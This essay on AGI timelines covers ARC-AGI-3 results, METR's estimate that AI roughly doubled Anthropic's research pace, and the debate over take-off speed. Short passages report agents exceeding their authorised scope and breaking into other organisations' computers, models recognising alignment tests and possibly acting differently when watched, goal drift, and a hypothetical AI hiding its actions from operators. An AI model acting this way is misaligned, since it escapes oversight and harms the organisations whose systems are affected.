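METR's tasks mostly call on skills that laboratories train for. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to avoid this. It puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions. The system has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it can't do well just by trying everything.

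People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments. The best AI system scored about 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The model was the same both times, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that shows a model what has happened, carries out its chosen actions and controls how much of the history it can see. The foundation uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Its Provider Adapter harness also gave Astra features that OpenAI had designed to manage context, which is the information available to a model when it chooses an action. Long games produce a lot of this information, and a player who forgets what a lever did forty moves ago will waste actions finding out again.

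The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival model, but 99.9% deserves more weight in judging what OpenAI's technology can do, because nobody has to deploy a model without its memory tools. The gap also suggests that many of Astra's failures in the Standard harness happened because it lost track of what it had discovered, not because it was unable to discover it.

ARC-AGI-3 is no longer evidence that AI can't learn to act in an unfamiliar world, though a sceptic could have cited it as strong evidence six months before. But the test's worlds are small and respond at once, and a bad guess wastes only a few moves. Those conditions seldom hold in work like running a hospital. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

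### World models

*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning a model that predicts its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent can aim either for a door to stick more than three times in ten attempts or for it to stick three times or fewer. Its choice shows which outcome it thinks is more likely, and enough such choices reveal the whole model. The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its world, which real agents rarely can.

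Broad success at unfamiliar tasks is therefore good evidence of a world model, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an example. Narrower success is much weaker evidence, as *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) shows. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the type behind language models on the orbits of planets, and it became very good at predicting where each planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which would be easy for someone who understood the orbits through Newton's law. The network's answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each set of solar systems the researchers tried.

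The network had found shortcuts that worked only for orbits, much like Constantin's chess engine, which could use only one representation of the game. The result shows that a system can make accurate predictions despite a poor understanding, and that researchers can detect this only by giving the system a new task that uses what it has learned. It doesn't show that Astra has the same weakness, because the network was far smaller than a commercial model and had learned only about orbits.

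LeCun's alternative has also produced results. Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2, a version of the architecture he proposed, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mido Assran and colleagues report that robots in two new laboratories used it to plan their movements, and that they picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. People had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, so the system didn't work out the whole plan. The robots did use a world model to choose physical actions, but moving objects is much simpler than the work a general agent would have to do.

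### Causal reasoning

Constantin thought machines would have to learn causation by intervening in the world, which coding agents do routinely. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. To make much progress on such a task, an agent must be able to tell which of its changes caused which result.

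More controlled experiments use a machine that psychologists invented to study children, which lights up when the right objects are on it. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version. The models chose which objects to place on the machine and then had to say which ones made it work. They usually got the answer when any one of those objects was enough, but had much more trouble when the machine needed two together, even with equally good evidence. Adults tend to make the same mistake.

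So language models could already learn causes by acting in 2025, but with a bias that might matter in research, where a method often helps only in combination with another. Newer models may have lost some of this bias. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on puzzles, including causal ones, without letting it write out its reasoning first. Astra did clearly better than earlier models on the causal puzzles. Its estimated 50% time horizon across all the puzzles was between 8 minutes and an hour, while the median forecast in an earlier study was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. But the puzzles supply all the relevant facts, so they test whether a model can reason about causes, not whether it can discover them.

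### Goals that survive a change in concepts

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Constantin's third capacity. One way to test it could be to give an agent a long job, change the meaning of a central category halfway through, as when zoologists decided that whales weren't fish, and check whether the agent still served the job's purpose.

The closest experiments test whether an agent can keep to a goal whose meaning stays fixed, which is easier than working out what the goal was for, as Constantin's official had to. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue one goal, such as a particular aim in a stock-trading simulation, and then put them under pressure from competing goals. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal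 for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Current models may be weak at this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, based partly on other users' complaints, but it is consistent with training on automatic checks. Checking whether software passes its tests, for example, doesn't reward the model for asking what the software was meant to do.

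Testing an AI system's goals is also becoming less reliable. A November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests, described in METR's notes, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the scenario looks fake. A model that knows it is in an alignment test may behave differently elsewhere.

In 2026, agents being tested at leading companies repeatedly pursued goals beyond the scope their developers had authorised, and some broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that agents can keep working towards a result despite many obstacles, and can take harmful steps that nobody asked for. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training for effectiveness tends to produce driven systems, whatever the developers intend. The incidents do not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, since an agent may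 only have been pursuing a better result on its assigned task. They also do not show that an agent's goals would survive a change in its concepts.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, who attribute the most serious break-in to a failure of OpenAI's security rather than an emerging superintelligence. They are probably right about superintelligence. But although poor security explains how the agents were able to get out, it doesn't explain why they tried. An agent can also do harm without stable lifelong goals, because a badly chosen goal that lasts one afternoon can be enough.

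### Continual learning

Current AI's clearest remaining gap is that it doesn't retain what it learns on the job. Nick Bostrom, also quoted in The Week, compares using it to working with a brilliant and highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". METR's time horizons can't show whether this is improving, because METR says its two-hour tasks represent what a new employee or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. A model could therefore reach a one-month horizon and still be no more useful in its second month on a job than in its first.

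Some experiments have let models change their own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, tested how well a model could learn short passages and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. Training directly on a passage barely helped, and the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach it to write its own notes, such as lists of what each passage implied. After training on those notes, it answered 47% correctly.

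The method also suffered from catastrophic forgetting, the problem Sutton hopes to solve. As the model learned successive passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. The model was small by commercial standards and the experiment is more than a year old, so laboratories may have better unpublished methods.

Companies use written notes and better context management as a substitute for changing a model's weights, and Astra's 99.9% shows how well that can work within a game. An agent with good notes may be able to finish a week-long programming job without changing its weights, but notes would help less with the judgement a researcher builds up over a year.

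## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

An AI system that retains nothing from earlier jobs can still speed up AI research, because its users remember what they have learned and can tell it what to do next. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect, since most of this research happens inside a few companies. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, and most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

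### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

Anthropic has committed itself to watching for this kind of acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached this point. It invited METR to look into the claim, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

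METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models. They also saw records of how efficient the training methods had become, and figures for headcount, computing power, code written and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

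The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the models' scores by date, and an unreleased model could be dated from the day most employees were able to use it. Scores began rising faster around October 2025. METR estimates that they have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), at about 29 points a year, up from about 15.

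The unreleased models make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace look more likely. thezvi thinks that with the public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic made one leap with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

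Part of that argument still holds. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If they are versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, as dprkay suspects, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

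METR's overall judgement of about twice the historical rate draws on more than this index. This judgement covers well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR is very uncertain about it and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the historical rate.

### How METR attributed most of it to AI

METR had reason to expect no large acceleration. Research gets harder over time, so doubling its pace should require a remarkable increase in some input. The obvious candidate was the computing power used to train models. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but METR is confident that its growth has not sped up.

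Other possible causes were a burst of hiring, a valuable new source of data or a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks these could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. AI was the cause that had clearly been growing. Interviewees described how it helped. One told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more ideas.

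METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Research would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it.

The guess about AI's contribution is less certain than the doubling itself. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the trend steepened. For the guess to be right, AI's contribution must have grown as those other causes faded. That could have happened, but a new training method with lasting benefits would produce a similar trend.

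METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no evidence of a significant one. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of these obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How uncertain the estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it leaves out the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Other assumptions give anything from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

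The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's figures for the earlier period may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the wider comparison understates Anthropic's progress.

| Estimate | How much faster Anthropic's progress became |
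|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Bot Mutiny, on METR's range under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Bot Mutiny, on METR's analysis with all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3–3) |

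These figures are different readings of much the same scores, so they can't confirm one another.

Anthropic's baseline pace, from before October 2025, may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers a program can check, and laboratories can train for such tasks directly. METR lists both as reasons its estimate may be too high. On the other hand, some growth rates appear to have increased again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

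### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. An outsider would need these to check the 80%. METR, which saw the evidence, says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

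Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

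McCandlish's reason is serious, because anyone who worries about an intelligence explosion should not want to spread instructions for causing one. But Anthropic's earlier disclosures give outsiders a reason to want the evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

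METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the review or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

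METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest: one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR added that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. It still criticised them, which is somewhat reassuring, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see the evidence is not fully independent of that company.

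### Whether Anthropic was catching up

The best public models don't seem to be improving as fast as we would expect if AI were doubling the pace of research across the industry. The top score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024.

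Epoch AI found that progress in AI ability began to accelerate in 2024, clearly so in three of the four measures it examined. It traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents contributed little to developing these models because they were still too weak.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that opened in 2024, thinks Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one OpenAI went through a year earlier. The best public score began to rise twice as fast in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's kept improving at their old pace. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, as its public scores show without any internal data. If AI agents had added a second acceleration to the first, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company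 seems to have doubled its pace only once.

This is the best alternative to METR's explanation because it accounts for both Anthropic's acceleration and the steady public trend. It also weakens the argument that a breakthrough couldn't have had such a lasting effect, since OpenAI's faster pace has continued for two years. Naam likewise attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the leaders.

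The catch-up explanation still has gaps. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't. A company that has only caught up should also slow to its competitors' pace, but nostalgebraist grants that Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI. Even the steady public trend could include a contribution from AI, if the gains from reasoning models were running out by 2026 and help from AI made up the difference. But OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so anyone who credits AI with doubling Anthropic's pace has to explain why OpenAI's hasn't doubled again. One possible answer is that public scores lag behind the models that companies already use internally.

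### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need computers to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting this research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

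Suppose AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive. If the number of computers stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. But the researchers would have twice as many ideas to test, so the company would have a strong incentive to buy more computers. If it doubles those as well, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain and computers for 45%. If the two together make up METR's 80%, AI's own share is 55% of that, or 44%.

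Anthropic would arguably have had less reason to buy the extra computers without AI, so it is reasonable to credit AI for them too when explaining why 2026 was fast. But doing so is misleading when predicting an intelligence explosion, because a feedback loop that needs a matching purchase of computers at every step can go only as fast as someone can pay for and install them.

The argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, so it needs figures for what the company bought and how it used the computers. METR saw some of these figures but could publish few of them. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project. Garicano and Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Naam points out that their analysis does not show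 how much of the gain came from AI.

### Why faster staff may not mean faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

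Even if the answers were accurate for some tasks, the company as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest reading, planning, discussing and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, a week's work takes 63% of a week, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast. The researcher also still has to wait for experiments to run on the same computers as before. In Greenblatt's model, staff have to become about 2.6 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast without extra computers.

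Much of the additional work is also worth less. If researchers used to try only their ten best ideas each month and can now try thirty, the extra twenty are ideas they would previously have skipped. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the work's *value* ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers suggest steady growth, though METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

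In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the increase implies for research. If the code is as good and as concise as before, every economic model he tried implies that researchers are more than twice as productive (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. His estimate depends heavily on the code being as good and as concise as before, but AI often writes longer code than a person would.

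Self-reports of AI speedups have been wrong before. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them a fifth, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

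The trial used tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about how useful AI is now. It is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. METR (2026) cited the difficulty of getting accurate answers in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

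Repeating the trial has become difficult because, as AI improves, fewer people are willing to work without it for comparison. In a February progress report, METR (2026) discussed newer data in which AI seemed more likely to be saving developers time. But many developers no longer wanted to do some kinds of work without AI, so they kept those tasks out of the experiment. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial would underestimate its benefit.

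### How much research AI can do alone

Most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". This matters because people who expect an intelligence explosion think the biggest gains will come when AI no longer has to wait for people.

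Anthropic tries to measure the change with an automation index, which rates how much of each piece of research Claude does. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The projection holds only if the remaining work is about as easy to hand over to Claude as the first 26%. That seems doubtful, since companies usually automate the easiest work first.

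OpenAI's records measure whether agents succeed at tasks. Naam contrasts the short tasks that agents do reliably in these records with Todd's estimate, based on AECI, of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. The gap is good evidence against using benchmark scores to measure how much research AI can do unsupervised, but it doesn't show that AI gives researchers little help.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks, OpenAI's October figure for tasks of about that length, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. The researcher spends 20 minutes checking every time and does the whole task by hand in the 54% of cases where the agent fails. The average is about 117 minutes instead of 180, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast even though the agent usually fails. If checking took 90 minutes, the agent would slow the researcher down slightly. The value of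 such agents therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can spot a bad result.

In open-ended research, spotting a bad result is often the hard part. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't copy the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

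Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an AI too harshly when it answers their question differently than they did. Companies have also released stronger models since July. Still, the agents could run experiments but did not produce research that experts would accept, which fits METR's finding that AI mainly speeds up research that people direct.

### Observations that could settle the disagreement

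If the catch-up explanation is right and a late switch to reasoning models caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, AECI should keep rising at about 29 points a year or slow down. If METR's explanation is right and AI is the main cause, the rise should get steeper as the models improve, and OpenAI and Google should see something similar. Sceptics would find it very hard to explain away a second clear acceleration at two or more companies whose research compute was growing no faster than before. If the models improved greatly over a year but AECI kept rising at the same rate, people who expect an explosion would have to accept that the feedback is weak or that something is cancelling it out.

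A company could get an answer sooner with an experiment. It could give similar research teams the same computing budget, let some use the newest model and limit others to one from a year earlier, and compare how much each team improved a training method over three months. This would hold computing power fixed, as Tadepalli's objection requires, and would measure improvements in the AI instead of lines of code or hours saved. The company would lose some progress, and teams limited to the older model might resent it, though they should find it more acceptable than losing AI altogether.

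Researchers could test whether AI can do without human direction by repeating the NeurIPS study with a few hundred unpublished questions. Experts would judge human and AI papers without knowing which were which. This would address Naam's main complaint, that forecasters rely on tidy benchmarks, by testing AI on real research. If the experts accepted AI papers about as often as human ones, it would be hard to argue that AI can only assist. Continued rejections despite rising benchmark scores would make it hard to use those scores to predict when research will be automated.

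## Whether a later AGI would mean a slower take-off

If METR has overestimated how much AI speeds up research, or if today's methods stall, AGI will probably arrive later than the AI Futures Project expects. The argument from research directions is about how long people will take to find the missing ideas. It implies nothing about how fast AI would improve once they had them, although people who accept the argument often hope that a late AGI would also bring a slower take-off.

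The speed of take-off depends more on why AGI is delayed than on how long. AGI could take another twenty years because researchers need two hundred improvements of about the same size and make ten a year. AI would then approach and pass human level gradually, unless something else sped it up. AGI could also take twenty years because researchers need a single idea that nobody has until then. In that case, AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

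Constantin expected a long wait for AGI because few people would look for the missing capacities. That reason fits the second world at least as well as the first, because if one of her rare mavericks succeeded, hardly anyone else would have been watching. But her three capacities could also arrive years apart, and if companies put each one to use as it arrived, the change would be more gradual. Thorstad thinks good ideas get steadily harder to find, which would delay AGI and also slow down whatever came after it, so his reason for expecting a late AGI is a better reason than Constantin's to expect a slow take-off.

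### Who holds each combination

Kokotajlo expects an early AGI and a fast take-off. Chalmers, writing in 2010, combined a late AGI with a fast take-off.

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of a late and slow arrival. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, say he likes to extrapolate from the share of the economy that AI has automated so far. They reject this method, which implies that full automation would take centuries because that share is so small. Hanson is an imperfect example, because he has mainly objected to the idea that one project could suddenly outgrow everyone else, and growth could be fast even if no single project did so.

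People committed to both an early AGI and a slow take-off are harder to find. Noah Smith comes closest, since he expects superhuman AI fairly soon but is agnostic about an intelligence explosion.

"Slow" can also mean only a few years in this debate. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Although four years is less time than many companies need to plan and build a factory, people used to call this a slow take-off because there is no sudden jump.

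### Byrnes's case for a late and sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case that AGI could come late and still lead to a very fast take-off. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become AGI. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI, probably 5 to 25 years after he wrote, though he stresses that nobody knows. He predicts that this AI would then go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most.

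Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it works as a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and evolution had little time to redesign the brain between our ape ancestors and us. Yet humans later invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and researchers haven't yet found.

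**Byrnes expects that getting from modest ability to superintelligence will take very little further research.** Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as children without a grammatical language did when they created Nicaraguan Sign Language. For a long time it would be worse than a language model at everything people cared about, and few people would pay attention to it. Byrnes thinks any obstacle big enough to keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from being useful at all. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled human player, and very little more to make far better than any human.

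Byrnes guesses that getting AI from clearly relevant to superintelligent would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he finds in *AI 2027* for the same gap. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could close the gap, perhaps within a week. Recursive self-improvement could make take-off faster still, but he doesn't think a fast take-off depends on it.

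**He also expects the system to need very little computing power.** He estimates that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. Research this cheap wouldn't need revenue from customers, so superintelligence might appear before anyone had released an earlier version.

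Much of this depends on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, and in the essay he doesn't argue for his graphics-card estimate or his claim that language models won't get to AGI. If they do, they may find the brain-like algorithm themselves or make it unnecessary, and his scenario wouldn't happen as he describes it. But his essay shows that one can consistently expect AGI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046.

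### The chips waiting for a new method

A new method could cause a fast take-off even if it needed far more computing power than Byrnes thinks, because companies are building huge numbers of chips for today's methods. From 2019 to 2025, the computing power of the leading clusters of AI chips grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that rate continued, a method discovered eight years from now could run on clusters about 1,500 times (2.5⁸) as powerful as today's. A training run that would occupy today's largest cluster for four years would then take about a day, if the work could be divided perfectly among the chips.

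Growth may well slow, since each step requires more money and electricity than the last. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the clusters would be only 26 times as powerful after eight years, and the same training run would take two months. Even then, a late discovery could spread much faster than an early one.

The people and software would already be in place too. Byrnes points out that a new method could now use "a zillion chips", established software, and many experts in running computations in parallel, all of which were much scarcer in 2018 and scarcer still in 2012. Even without these advantages, language models improved faster than a reasonable person would have predicted. AI first passed a science test for 13-year-olds in 2019, only a few years before it was solving some research-level mathematics problems. Someone in 2000 might have expected that gap to be at least ten years.

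Plentiful chips could also make a take-off more gradual. With enough of them, a company could run a crude, wasteful version of a new method years before anyone made it efficient. The next question is whether such crude versions would be useful.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, long before language models existed. They continued in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and the posts came out as an ebook in 2013. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, they focused on how likely a very rapid take-off was, but also covered recursive self-improvement and the copying of human brains into computers.

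Yudkowsky defended the scenario that Byrnes partly revives, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. In a passage that appears on Luke Muehlhauser's website, Hanson said this "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". One of his reasons was that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to how well it worked. If so, a single insight was unlikely to put one team far ahead.

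More recent evidence on Hanson's claim is mixed. The transformer was a new design and made a great difference. But a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* points out that several rival designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another reader replies that the rivals may share a weakness because they all take the same general approach, in which case their failure to beat the transformer is weak evidence about how well a truly different method would work.

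Both men also made predictions that don't bear directly on speed. A later scorecard, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, counts Yudkowsky as right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, was not a promising route to machine intelligence. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. Neither result shows whether one project can suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

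### Christiano's argument that worse versions come first

By 2018, Paul Christiano had become the main defender of gradual change. His essay "Takeoff Speeds" drew a long reply from Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published together with a conversation between them. In steps, Christiano's argument is:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
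2. The slightly worse one would already transform the world, with economic growth and military power almost as great.
3. The incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already changed dramatically.

Christiano also offered a test, under which a take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano, notes that even his slow take-off is much faster than any mainstream view implies.

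Yudkowsky disputed the second step. He accepted that there is usually an earlier version, but denied that one with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. Shortly before scientists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, their pile of uranium and graphite had nearly all its final parts but produced hardly any power. He thought an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators might likewise do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act.

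The reactor shows that technologies can have thresholds. Physicists can calculate where a chain reaction starts, but nobody has shown that intelligence has a similar threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that large, sudden jumps in technology seem to be rare, and examines reasons AGI might be an exception.

One of those reasons is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are closely related, yet only humans build spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, so there was no pressure to produce something halfway. Companies, by contrast, will try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows that a small design change can bring many skills at once. Both points seem right to me as descriptions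 of evolution, but we can't infer from them whether AI developers will come across such a change before or after they have useful systems.

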